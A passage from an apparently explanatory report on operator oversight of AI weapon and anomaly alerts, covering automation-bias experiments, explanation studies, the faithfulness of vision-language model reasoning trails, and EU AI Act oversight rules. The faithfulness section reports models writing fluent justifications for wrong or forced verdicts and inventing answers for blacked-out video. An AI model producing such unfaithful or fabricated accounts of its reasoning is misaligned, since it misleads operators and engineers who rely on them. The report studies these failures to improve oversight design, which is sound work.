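Both graded schemes significantly reduced needless responses but did not reliably change the number of misses. If the students chose at random among alerts of the same colour, they reworked about 22 good containers under plain red alarms, 10 under two colours and 9 under three. With two colours, about 15 of the 29 true alerts were yellow, and students left most of those unanswered, so the cry-wolf effect had shifted to the yellow alerts.

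Wiczorek and colleagues suspect that students shown three colours treated yellow as green. If so, a plain alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked as well.

Colour-graded alarms could be more useful when people can also check the alerts, because the colours show which to check first. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey combined graded alarms with checking in two studies, reported in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*. Graded alarms had no advantage over plain ones when checking was more demanding, even though guidance on where to look should help most then.

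A red alert is also less reliable when real events are rare. In the plant, 88% of red alerts were true. At the invented station from the first section, only about 7% of alerts would be true even at the highest threshold. A red alert there would be less credible than a yellow one in the experiment, and operators would soon learn to trust it less.

### Studies with surveillance pictures

For *Semi-automated CCTV surveillance*, Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore (2013) built a simulated system that displayed its confidence level while people detected and tracked targets. When the confidence information was reliable, people had a lower workload and more attention to spare for a second task. *Automatic Components of Integrated CCTV Surveillance Systems* (2009), an earlier conference paper by the same team, reports the same benefit from confidence information but no evidence that a more accurate system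 reduced workload.

A lighter workload is useful, since Manzey's student participants stopped checking when they were busy. But it doesn't show that operators decide better, because they can also feel less burdened when they have stopped checking. The benefit depended on reliable confidence information, which is easier to provide in a simulation than at a real site.

In *Hybrid Security Systems*, Ameen, Stone and colleagues (2024) had thirty people watch a 20-minute video of a crowd and point out abnormal behaviour, first without help and two weeks later with real software that marked what it had detected. Half of them had received training. With the software, the untrained group responded faster and found more of the abnormal behaviour, but also made more mistakes. The trained group found more without making more mistakes.

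Training may protect people from the software's errors, but some of the improvement could be practice, because the assisted session always came second, apparently with the same video. Practice is a less likely reason for the untrained group's extra mistakes, which look more like commission errors. Each group had about 15 people, so the difference between them needs to be replicated before anyone bases a training policy on it.

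### When an explanation makes a wrong answer convincing

Marking an object on a screen is a very simple kind of explanation. Researchers have tested more detailed ones mainly outside surveillance, in experiments where a computer recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. They call accepting a wrong recommendation "overreliance", which is close to what this reference calls a commission error.

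The largest of these studies, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), recruited 1,626 participants online. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. Bansal and colleagues chose the items so that the software and an unaided person were about equally accurate. In many earlier studies the software had been much more accurate than the people, so an explanation could improve their results merely by persuading them to agree with the software.

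On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the software 84%. People who saw the software's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Accuracy was no higher, at 88%, when the words behind the answer were also highlighted. Explanations did not significantly improve the overall results on the books or the law-school questions either.

For the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explanations made people more accurate when the software was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out in the totals. Someone who sees praise highlighted in the first sentence of a review may never read the complaint at the end. Similarly, an operator who sees the three frames in which an object looks most like a gun could miss footage showing that it isn't one.

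No software of the time could write reasonable explanations for the law-school questions, so the researchers used a preparation book. It explained only the correct answers, so one researcher wrote a supporting argument for each wrong answer. When the software chose wrongly, people therefore read a competent argument for the wrong answer. A vision-language model that mistakes an umbrella for a gun can produce a similar argument by describing the long dark shape and the way the man grips it.

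The book reviews were an exception. When the software misjudged a review, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only the software's confidence. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people easily judged correctly by themselves, so participants may have noticed the errors and become more sceptical.

In another version, Bansal and colleagues highlighted the best evidence for both the software's answer and the opposite one on the half of the reviews where the software was less confident. Those 25 reviews contained seven of the software's eight mistakes. People agreed with the software less often on them, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. This version is the closest these experiments come to testing the previous section's advice to include the clear frame with the lowest gun score. Counter-evidence seems to make people less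 ready to agree with the software, but it has not been shown that operators would then decide better.

### Making the check easier

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that these explanations failed because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. A person who has to read the whole review to check a highlighted phrase might as well ignore the highlight, or accept the AI's answer without checking it.

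One study tested this with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits was the true one, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, a coloured line showed the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the error.

On large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, the line reduced overreliance. It made no difference on small mazes, which people could solve at a glance. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted an effect on medium mazes too, but found no clear one.

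Other participants got the same route in words ("left, up, right") instead of as a coloured line. They accepted wrong answers about as often as people who got no explanation, presumably because tracing a list of directions through a maze is tedious. This supports the previous section's advice to link each claim in a written account to a frame, since a frame is closer to the coloured line than to a list of directions.

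In a small follow-up, the line turned blue after crossing a wall. None of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. That is encouraging but not very practical, because software that could detect that its route had crossed a wall would not have recommended the exit. Likewise, a detector that could recognise the umbrella would not have raised the alert. At most, a console can highlight where the evidence is weakest, such as the seconds when a pillar hides the man's hand.

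In a further experiment with 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for a correct answer than when they earned one cent.

### Making people think first

A console can also make it harder to accept an alert without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers and gave reasons. Some participants saw the suggestion at once, with or without a statement of the AI's confidence. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

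Together, the three designs that held the suggestion back significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing it immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a control room could not count on it for every operator.

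The most demanding display in the previous section also requires people to choose before they see the recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people decided better when they saw a recommendation only after deciding on their own. This is the best support here for showing operators the evidence before the system's verdict.

Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that, besides being disliked, these designs made people follow fewer correct suggestions. In a control room, some of those suggestions would be alerts for real guns. The 30-second wait would also be far too long for a weapon alert, but with an abandoned suitcase the operator has time to look first and read the verdict afterwards.

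### When evidence helps

Two conditions explain the mixed results. Evidence should help when checking it is easier than doing the task unaided, and when it can show that the system is wrong. The table applies these conditions to the experiments.

| Evidence | Easier than the unaided task? | Able to show an error? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat image of a container (Manzey and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Better decisions, except when alarms were nearly always right |
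| Line through a large maze (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Less overreliance |
| Line through a medium maze | Probably | Yes | No clear effect |
| Line through a small maze | No | Yes | No clear effect |
| Written directions through a large maze | Hardly | Yes | No clear effect |
| Highlighted words in a beer review (Bansal and colleagues) | Hardly | Seldom | More overreliance |
| Argument for a law-school answer | Hardly | Seldom | More overreliance |

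The explanation fits most rows, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because Vasconcelos and colleagues designed the mazes to test the first condition and already knew about the review experiments when they proposed the explanation. Its prediction seems wrong only for the medium maze.

Ease of checking does not fully explain some results outside the table. Students in Skitka's study could check the aid against accurate gauges on the same screen, but still followed most of its wrong instructions. Students in Manzey's study hardly changed their behaviour when checking took nearly twice as long, but changed it a good deal when they had another task to do. Changing only the timing of the AI's suggestion made participants in Buçinca's study rely less on the AI, although the reasons given with the suggestion were no easier to check.

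The two conditions therefore look necessary, or nearly so, but not sufficient, because the operator also needs enough time to look at the evidence and has to actually look at it. A ten-second clip easily meets the first condition, since watching it is much less work than finding the man among 60 cameras. It meets the second only if the picture is sharp enough to show that the object is an umbrella, and a view from another camera will often show this better. A paragraph explaining why the object is probably a gun may well fail both conditions.

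### From the laboratory to the control room

Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online, paid small sums for short sessions. Real operators have more experience and more at stake, which should help, but experts also become complacent, and operators' shifts are far longer than the experimental sessions.

The experiments also gave people more help than most operators get. In practice sessions, a buzzer sounded after every mistake Manzey's students made, and the heat image was never wrong. But footage can be ambiguous even when an operator examines it, as with the bag of crisps at Kenwood High School.

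The rarity of real events is a bigger problem. In Manzey's first experiment, even the students with the least reliable alarms got a true one every three or four minutes. At the invented station, about one alert in 106 is for a real gun, so an operator who handles ten alerts a shift would see one every ten or eleven shifts. Real guns would be far rarer at most real sites. In the laboratory, one additional task made students ignore most alarms when 10% were true. I expect operators to do worse when fewer than 1% are true and they also have to answer the telephone, but these experiments did not test rates that low.

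In the explanation experiments, the advice was right 80% of the time in the mazes and 84% of the time in the reviews, so the main danger was agreeing too readily. A weapon-detection operator whose alerts are 99% false is more likely to cancel a real one out of habit, and a persuasive account might occasionally prevent that. All three studies predate the current vision-language models, which can write a fluent account of almost any picture. More fluent accounts could make errors easier to find if they point to the right details, or harder if they only argue for the alert.

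However, persuading operators to confirm more real alerts also causes many more needless callouts. If a written account raised the share of true alerts that the station's operator confirms from 90% to 95%, and the share of false ones from 2% to 5%, then for every million sightings, confirmed real guns would rise from about 0.86 to 0.90 and needless callouts from two to five. That is roughly 63 more needless callouts for each additional gun. An organisation might accept this if a guard walks over to look, but probably not if every callout sends armed police.

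## Does a written reasoning trail show why the system raised the alert?

A written reasoning trail usually does not show why the system raised the alert. In many systems, one program raises the alert and another writes the text afterwards. The second program may write much the same sentence, such as "a man grips a pistol", whether the alert is right or wrong, but an operator who reads it beside the alert will naturally take it as the reason for the alert.

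Researchers distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. A plausible explanation satisfies its readers, while a faithful one reflects how the model reached its output (*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, 2026). Suppose a detector reacts to any dark shape against a pale coat, and its written reasoning describes a pistol that really is there. The reasoning is true and plausible but unfaithful, because the detector reacted to the dark shape and would react the same way to a dark umbrella.

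### Logs, heat maps and written accounts

A processing log is one of three very different things a console may present as the system's reasoning. It lists what the software did, for instance that an object on camera 14 scored 0.91 and stayed above the threshold for two seconds. Barring a bug, the log is accurate, because the software writes each entry as it performs the step. But it doesn't show what in the picture produced the score.

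A heat map colours the parts of the picture that most affected the score, and a box marks where the detector located an object. Both point to a region without showing what in it the detector responded to. If the region is a man's hand, that may have been the object in it, the glove or the contrast with his coat. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, write that many detectors of unusual events score lists of numbers that another model has produced from the video, not the pixels themselves. They also cite a finding by Liu and Ma that such detectors use the background of a scene as a cue, so footage of an alley might score highly partly because of the location.

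A written account from a vision-language model is the easiest of the three to read, and has the weakest connection to the alert.

### When another model writes the text

According to D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, many systems that both score and describe video produce the score and the text in separate branches, and the score does not depend on the text. They demonstrated this with Holmes-VAU, a vision-language system for explaining unusual events, on three videos that its developers supply. They asked it for an explanation in the ordinary way, then asked what would be unusual if some element of the scene were absent.

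For a robbery video, a hypothetical question changed the system's explanation but hardly moved its score. That isn't a fault in itself, since the footage hadn't changed. For an earthquake video, the ordinary explanation reported a car accident, although the score stayed below 0.2 throughout. For a storm video, the system described a tornado even after being told to disregard the wind. Because the text and the score moved independently, an operator can't use one to understand the other. Three videos are enough to show that this happens, but too few to show how often.

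Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Representation–Behavior Alignment for Explainable Weakly-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, measured whether a system's written explanation shows why it reached its verdict, using sets of 10,000 clips. Their main model, Qwen3.5-9B, receives four frames, writes "Normal" or "Abnormal", and then describes the evidence. They compared the released model with their adjusted version, RBA, and with a system in which a classifier decides and a separate captioner writes the text. They also forced the opposite verdict on each system and checked whether the text justified it. Two language models judged the results, and the figures from the two judges differed by less than one percentage point.

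| System | Text agrees with the verdict | Text justifies a forced verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier and captioner | 43% | 94% |
| Qwen3.5-9B as released | 78% | 86% |
| RBA | 91% | 37% |

With a separate captioner, the text agreed with the verdict less than half of the time. The released model's text agreed with its own verdicts 78% of the time, but the model also generated justifications for 86% of the verdicts that the researchers had forced on it, so agreement alone is poor evidence of faithfulness.

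These rates suggest that a supporting paragraph should sway an operator very little. On correct decisions, the released model's explanations passed the judges' test about 95% of the time. If a model wrote a supporting paragraph for 95% of true alerts and 86% of false ones, the paragraph would multiply the odds that an alert is real by 95/86, or 1.1. At the invented station, the chance that an alert is real would rise from 0.9% to about 1.0%. With rates like RBA's, 96% and 37%, it would rise to about 2.3%. These figures come from another task, and forcing a verdict on a model is harsher than most prompts. But a console that tells a model "a weapon has been detected" and asks it to explain why does something similar.

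Huang and colleagues also found that the model's verdicts left out much of the information it had extracted from the video. On XD-Violence, a standard set of violent and ordinary clips, its verdicts of "Normal" or "Abnormal" had an average precision of 0.73, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A simple formula applied to the model's internal numbers reached 0.96, although the researchers needed frame-by-frame labels to find it. RBA's small adjustment raised the verdicts' score to 0.83, but the gain disappeared when the researchers trained the same small part of the model to write explanations as well. A buyer should therefore ask whether a supplier measured detection before or after training the system to write explanations.

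### When the prompt names the crime

Cavasin and colleagues named the suspected crime in every question they asked about a frame. As a control, they asked about all 13 crimes on 50 ordinary videos. InstructBLIP answered "Yes" for 42% of frames and DeepSeek-VL for 17%, compared with 1.4% for LLaVA-1.5. It is unclear from this experiment how much naming the crime contributed to these answers, because every question named one.

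A prompt that names the event also limits what the text can reveal. A model that must answer whether a frame shows a fight has little opportunity to report that two friends are hugging. It might mention the hug if the prompt instead asked it to describe the people and their movements.

### Details that are not in the frames

The simplest way to test whether a model invents its answers is to give it a video with nothing to see. In *Accuracy Is Not Evidence*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models to find when a described event happened in a video of everyday activity, such as someone fixing a doorknob, and then turned every frame black. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still gave a start and end time for 12% of the questions. After ordinary training on 2,400 examples with correct times, it did so for 78%. Two publicly available models trained for the task, Time-R1 and TimeZero, gave times for 80% and 97%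 of the black videos.

The trained models were more accurate on normal videos, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred them. But some of that accuracy was possible without using the video, since always guessing the first ten seconds achieved two thirds of the untrained model's accuracy.

Invented details are harder to spot when the model has an image and gets some of it right. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) asks models to reason about small differences between images, and separates failures to perceive a detail from reasoning that departs from what the model perceived. *DeFacto* (2025) describes another case, in which the model gives a correct answer based on the wrong evidence. In a control room, the system might raise an alert for a real gun but describe the wrong man in its written reasoning.

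Different models can also describe the same footage differently. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev had three vision-language models list the people in crime videos, their actions and the outcomes, and link them together. The models' outputs broadly agreed on what was present, but far less on which person's action led to which outcome. Agreement on those links scored between 0.14 and 0.25, where 1 is full agreement. For comparison, two different videos of the same type of crime scored between 0.11 and 0.17. A model's claim that one man pushed another is therefore much less reliable than its claim that there were two men, even though the push matters more to the police.

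### Does the text follow the evidence?

If an object influenced a model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* tests this on eight openly available models. The researchers built about 5,300 test cases from some 3,400 photographs, using editing software to remove one object in each case. They measured how far the model's answer probabilities shifted and checked whether its explanation mentioned the object.

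The correlation between how much an object influenced the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it was weak. A correlation of 0 would mean that explanations mention influential objects no more often than irrelevant ones. The correlation averaged 0.30 on one set of photographs and 0.26 on the other when models answered first and explained afterwards, but only 0.20 and 0.13 when they reasoned step by step before answering. In these tests, text written before the answer was therefore a poorer guide to what influenced it than text written afterwards, even though it may look more like the reasoning behind the answer.

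The same models scored between 86% and 96% on a simpler test, which counts a failure only if the top answer changes and the explanation omits the object. Most answers didn't change, so most examples passed automatically. For Qwen3.5-9B answering first, 4% of examples failed on one set, and removing an object changed about 9.4% of answers in a sample of 500. If that rate holds for the whole set, the explanation omitted the object in roughly four of every ten cases that could have failed. Some of those omissions may be correct, because the object may not have affected the answer. Running a photograph through the editor without removing anything changed 3.6% of answers. A supplier could still use this test to advertise 96% faithfulness.

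Jin and colleagues applied the same idea to video. They blacked out the frames that showed the event and, as a placebo, the same number of frames elsewhere. Let ℓ(event hidden) and ℓ(others hidden) be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer in each case, averaged over the pieces of text in the answer. The dependence on the event is

ψ = ℓ(others hidden) − ℓ(event hidden)

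A ψ of zero means that hiding the event lowers the probability of the correct answer no more than hiding other footage does. For the untrained model, ψ was about 0.2, so hiding the event made each piece of the correct answer about 18% less probable than hiding other frames did. Six kinds of training for accuracy raised the share of correct answers by 9 to 20 percentage points, but none increased ψ by more than chance could explain. Training a model directly on the difference between hiding the event and hiding other frames raised ψ by about 1.6. Training can therefore make a model depend more on the evidence, but improving its accuracy doesn't necessarily do so.

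Some models also ignore the order of events. In *INFACT* (2026), a benchmark for video models, several open models gave the same answers to questions about order after the frames had been shuffled or reversed, and so scored 0 for sensitivity on one part of the test, while Gemini3-flash scored 0.719. A model that ignores order can't reliably distinguish a man leaving a bag from a man collecting one. Including images in the reasoning may not help either. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) reports that models largely ignored the visual evidence in reasoning chains that mixed images with text.

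Few of these experiments used surveillance footage, and most tested fairly small open models. A newer or larger model may do better, but a buyer can only find out by testing it on their own cameras.

### Checks a designer can run

Designers can test a written account by hiding the frames it cites and running the system again. They should rerun the detector and the text model separately, because the two results mean different things.

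| Detector's score | Written account | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Changes | Both depend on the cited frames, though perhaps on different details |
| Falls | Stays the same | The text does not describe the basis of the alert |
| Stays the same | Changes | The alert rests on something the text does not cite |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | Neither depends on those frames, or other frames show the same object |

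If the object is visible for two seconds, hiding one keyframe proves little because other frames still show it, so the test has to hide every frame that does. The test also needs a control that hides the same number of other frames. Suppose hiding the cited frames removes the word "weapon" from 70 of 200 accounts. The citations explain only about ten of those changes if the control removes the word from 60 accounts, but about 65 if it removes the word from five.

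The placebo, a random removal of the same size, matters because models react to strange input. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev altered the numbers that six detectors receive to remove the actions and outcomes in each scene. The detectors' scores fell by between 4.2 and 6.8 points on a 100-point measure of how well they rank abnormal frames above normal ones. Random removals changed the scores by at most 1.5 points. But when the researchers trained their editing software to make the targeted removals stand out, random removals lowered the scores more than targeted ones for four of the six detectors. A badly designed test can therefore produce large effects that have nothing to do with the evidence. Even a well-designed test describes a detector's behaviour over a whole dataset and can't explain an individual alert.

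Replacing an object often looks more natural than blacking out a frame. A designer could put a telephone in the man's hand. The designer could also run the original picture through the editor without changing anything in it, to measure the effect of editing alone.

A neutral prompt tests whether the model's text depends on the prompt suggesting a weapon. The designer asks the model what each person is holding, without mentioning weapons, and allows "can't tell" as an answer. If "pistol" appears only when the prompt contains "weapon", the console shouldn't display it as an observation. However, the model may overlook a small gun when the prompt doesn't mention weapons.

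Software can also check each claim against its frame. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) split a model's reasoning into statements about what is visible and inferences from them. Another vision-language model checks the visual statements against the image, and the first model rewrites those that fail. *Instance-Aligned Captions for Explainable Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) links each claim to the outline of a particular person or object, so the checker can examine that specific area. These methods can make the text more accurate, but they don't make it reflect why the system raised the alert. The checking model may also repeat the first model's mistake, such as taking an umbrella for a gun.

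Finally, the system should keep the original text, the prompt, the frames it sent and the model version. If software later corrects "pistol" to "dark object", the log should include both wordings, because the operator may have acted on the first. Without the model version, nobody can repeat the test after an update.

### "A person holds a pistol"

In an invented case, a camera at a station entrance triggers a weapon alert. The reasoning trail reads: "A person holds a pistol and points it at a woman by the ticket machine." The cited frame shows a dark, palm-length object in someone's right hand.

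| Claim | What the frame shows | What the console should display |
|---|---|---|
| A person holds something | A hand around a dark object | "A person holds a dark object in the right hand" |
| The object is a pistol | No visible barrel or trigger | "Possible weapon, not confirmed" |
| The person points it at a woman | A woman stands nearby, but the direction of the object is unclear | Nothing |

The designer investigates the case afterwards, since an operator with a live alert has no time for experiments. When the designer reruns the model with a neutral prompt, it outputs "a dark object, perhaps a telephone". This suggests that "pistol" came partly from the original prompt, which named a weapon, though it doesn't prove that the object is a telephone.

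The designer next hides the object in every frame. The detector's score drops from 0.88 to 0.10, but the text model, given the same prompt as before, still produces a sentence about a pistol. When the designer hides an equally large patch of wall instead, neither output changes. The detector evidently responded to something in or around the hand, but the sentence about the pistol was not based on that response. One case could be a fluke, so the designer repeats the test on a few hundred alerts before deciding whether to change the prompt or remove the text.

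### When an unfaithful account still helps

A written trail can help an operator check for a gun even if the model that wrote it had no information about why the detector fired. An instruction such as "look at the right hand at 16:02:14" is useful when the footage can settle the question and the operator has time to watch it. If the frame clearly shows a telephone, the operator loses a few seconds to the wrong word "pistol" but doesn't have to search the footage.

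An operator can't check a written explanation against the footage when the picture is ambiguous. If a dark object at a station entrance could be a gun or a telephone, looking at the frame for longer won't settle which it is, and the word "pistol" in the explanation is a guess that looks like evidence. Public-safety professionals who tried the console built by Zhou and colleagues reported greater confidence with model-written explanations, but that is welcome only if the confidence comes from the footage.

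An operator can check the model's explanation against the footage, but some people who act on the alert never see the footage. A dispatcher may receive only the explanation, and if it mentions a pistol, officers may arrive expecting one. The console should therefore send these people what the operator confirmed and leave out the model's explanation.

Engineers most need the reasoning trail to be faithful. If it gives umbrellas as the cause of false alerts, engineers may collect thousands of pictures of umbrellas and retrain the detector. But the false alerts will continue if the detector was actually reacting to the pale wall behind the ticket machine.

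## What does the EU AI Act require of the console and of the people using it?

The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, and most gun detectors probably are not in that class. For a high-risk system, the provider has to design a console that lets people oversee the system effectively, and the deployer has to assign oversight to people with the skill and authority to overrule the software. The provider is the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. A railway company that buys a detector for its control room is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both.

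Only the Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding. EU and national authorities publish guidance, which courts can reject, and interpretations by lawyers and academics have no official force. The Act's provisions on oversight are short, so much of the practical detail comes from these non-binding sources.

### Which surveillance systems are high-risk?

Article 6 classes an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU laws listed in Annex I and needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. The second is when the system's intended purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

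According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only a system's intended purpose determines whether it is on the Annex III list, so adding a confirmation step does not take it off. Human oversight is required because a system is on the list. The table applies the draft to four kinds of system.

| System | Likely classification | What could change it |
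|---|---|---|
| Ceiling cameras that compare passing faces with a watchlist | High-risk | People knowingly present their faces to a scanner |
| Detector of guns in hands | Not high-risk | The software decides when or where to send the police |
| Anomaly detector on a railway | Probably not high-risk | It is a safety component of railway equipment, or it infers emotions |
| Police tool for analysing video | Depends on the task | It profiles individuals or assesses the reliability of evidence |

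The face-matching cameras fall most clearly under point 1(a) of Annex III, which covers remote biometric identification. This means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing features such as faces with a database. According to the European Commission, surveillance cameras on the walls or ceiling of a metro station are covered, but a ticket gate that passengers deliberately approach to have their faces scanned is not.

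Gun detectors recognise objects and do not need biometric data. The European Commission lists weapon detection among the police tools that generally fall outside the high-risk class, along with software that detects fighting stances or postures suggesting that someone is holding a weapon. Using the detector in a school does not change this classification, because the education part of Annex III covers the detection of prohibited behaviour only during tests. If a European school used a system like the one at Kenwood High School, Article 14 would probably not apply to it.

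A gun detector could become high-risk if it also decides on the response. Point 5(d) of Annex III covers systems that dispatch emergency services or set priorities for dispatching them. The European Commission excludes software that only warns of an emergency, unless the provider specifically intends it to decide when or where to send responders. One of its high-risk examples is a wildfire system that either triggers the dispatch or clearly recommends how to allocate staff, even though people still make the decisions. By analogy, the station's detector would fall outside point 5(d) if its card read "possible weapon", but could fall under it if the card recommended sending two armed patrols. A system that forwards unanswered alerts to the police is harder to classify, since a police dispatcher may still decide whether anyone goes.

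Railways are the least certain of the four. The infrastructure part of Annex III covers digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not rail. The European Commission mentions thermal cameras that warn a driver or security team about trespassers on the tracks, but only as an example of what is not biometric identification. Rail systems could still count as high-risk through the product route, because Annex I includes the EU directive on rail interoperability.

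According to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the Commission's draft recognises two kinds of safety component: those meant to prevent or reduce danger, and those whose failure would cause it. Software that stops a train when someone falls onto the track fits either description, but software that shows an operator an unattended suitcase fits much less clearly. Even a high-risk railway component would not come directly under Article 14, because the Act leaves the detailed requirements for such products to railway legislation.

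Operators of other infrastructure face a contradiction in the draft. The European Commission counts monitoring for dangerous situations as a possible safety function, but excludes patrol robots in heating plants because they can detect problems but not act on them. It also excludes components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties. That exclusion seems to cover an intruder alarm at a waterworks.

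Whether a police tool is high-risk depends on its task. The European Commission includes software that singles out potential suspects from personal data, and software that checks whether CCTV footage is authentic. It excludes software that follows a fleeing suspect by clothing colour and body outline, or that links similar crimes without profiling anyone. MRVS, the patrol-robot console described earlier, labels incidents and searches for people by their clothing, so it resembles the excluded tools. It would probably become high-risk if it began to rate how likely a particular person was to be an offender. A private monitoring company would come under the same rules if the police delegated this work to it.

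Annex III has a separate entry for workplace systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. Software that watched for theft at the diamond plant in Donald's study might therefore be high-risk, but a gun detector at the plant's gate would not be.

### Exemptions and the status of the guidelines

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system on the Annex III list if, for instance, the system performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. Systems that profile individuals never qualify. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, but must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, where a deployer can look it up.

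In its draft, the European Commission interprets the exemption narrowly. Software that scores or ranks material relevant to a decision does more than a procedural task, and software that evaluates a specific case does more than prepare for the assessment. A face match with a score would not qualify on either ground. The Commission treats modules that jointly influence a decision as one system, so a provider cannot obtain the exemption by splitting a system into modules that look harmless separately.

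The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the exemption ignores automation bias, the problem Article 14 names, because people can rely too much on a system even if its provider describes it as mere support. They suggest that providers should have to consider this bias when they assess whether a system qualifies for the exemption.

The guidelines will not finally settle any of this, because the European Commission acknowledges in the general part of its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The compliance-software company Secure Privacy reports that the consultation ran until 23 July 2026 and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. It advises any provider that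 departs from the guidelines to keep a written record of its reasons, which is sensible, although the company sells help with compliance.

### When do the rules start to apply?

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments passed in 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Another firm, Arthur Cox, gives the same date for Annex III.

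Some systems will be exempt for longer because, under Article 111(2), the rules generally apply to a system already on the market on the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. A private company that buys a face-matching system shortly before December 2027 could therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying.

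Other rules already apply to users. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned certain practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and most live face identification by police in public places. Data protection law also applies to cameras, regardless of the software that analyses the pictures. For example, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment before it systematically monitors a public area on a large scale.

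Article 22 of the GDPR also restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice treated a credit score as such a decision where a lender's final choice depended decisively on it. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that an organisation could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still breach Article 22. If a court applied the same reasoning to surveillance, a guard who ejected people from a shop because of face matches, without looking at the pictures, might not count as a human decision-maker. A separate directive applies a similar rule to the police.

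### Article 14, paragraphs 1 to 3

The station's gun detector would become high-risk if its provider added a function that decides which patrols to send. Paragraph 1 of the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* would then require the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use.

Compliance depends mostly on whether people can oversee the system "effectively." A console with a cancel button would hardly qualify if the picture were too blurred to tell an umbrella from a gun, or if one operator had to clear 27 alerts an hour between phone calls. But the Act sets no minimum time per alert and no maximum number of alerts per operator, so a regulator would have to argue from the circumstances.

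Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse that the provider can reasonably foresee. After Kenwood, a provider can foresee that someone will act on a cancelled alert. Transport for London's trial showed that an organisation with too many alerts may set the system to acknowledge them automatically. A provider could therefore make the console display a cancellation across every copy of the image and log automatic acknowledgements separately from human ones.

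Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. It could, for example, build in a timer that passes unanswered alerts to a supervisor, and instruct the deployer to keep a supervisor on duty, because the timer is useless if nobody is there to receive the alert.

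### The five abilities in paragraph 4

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable the people overseeing it to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Under point (a), they must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for faults. The instructions should give the hit rate and the false alarm rate in conditions like the station's, such as at night and in crowds, and the console should mark every camera on which detection is off or the lens is dirty. Omnilert attributed the miss at Antioch High School to a limitation of this kind, and operators can allow for a limitation only if they know about it. Staff also need time to notice changes. If alerts halve after a software update, the detector may have improved, or it may have started to miss guns.

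Point (b) is to remain aware of automation bias. The experiments described earlier suggest that a warning in the manual, the easiest way to comply, would achieve little.

In its guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), proposes that providers supply a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs. Deployers would use it in testing and training to see whether staff catch the errors. This fits the finding by Bahner and colleagues that people learn to distrust the particular thing they have seen fail. AESIA would confine the mode to test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real one.

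Point (c) requires that operators be able to interpret the output correctly. A detector score alone is easy to misread, so the console should show the camera's record of real and false alerts instead. Only the deployer can supply that record, because it depends on the site.

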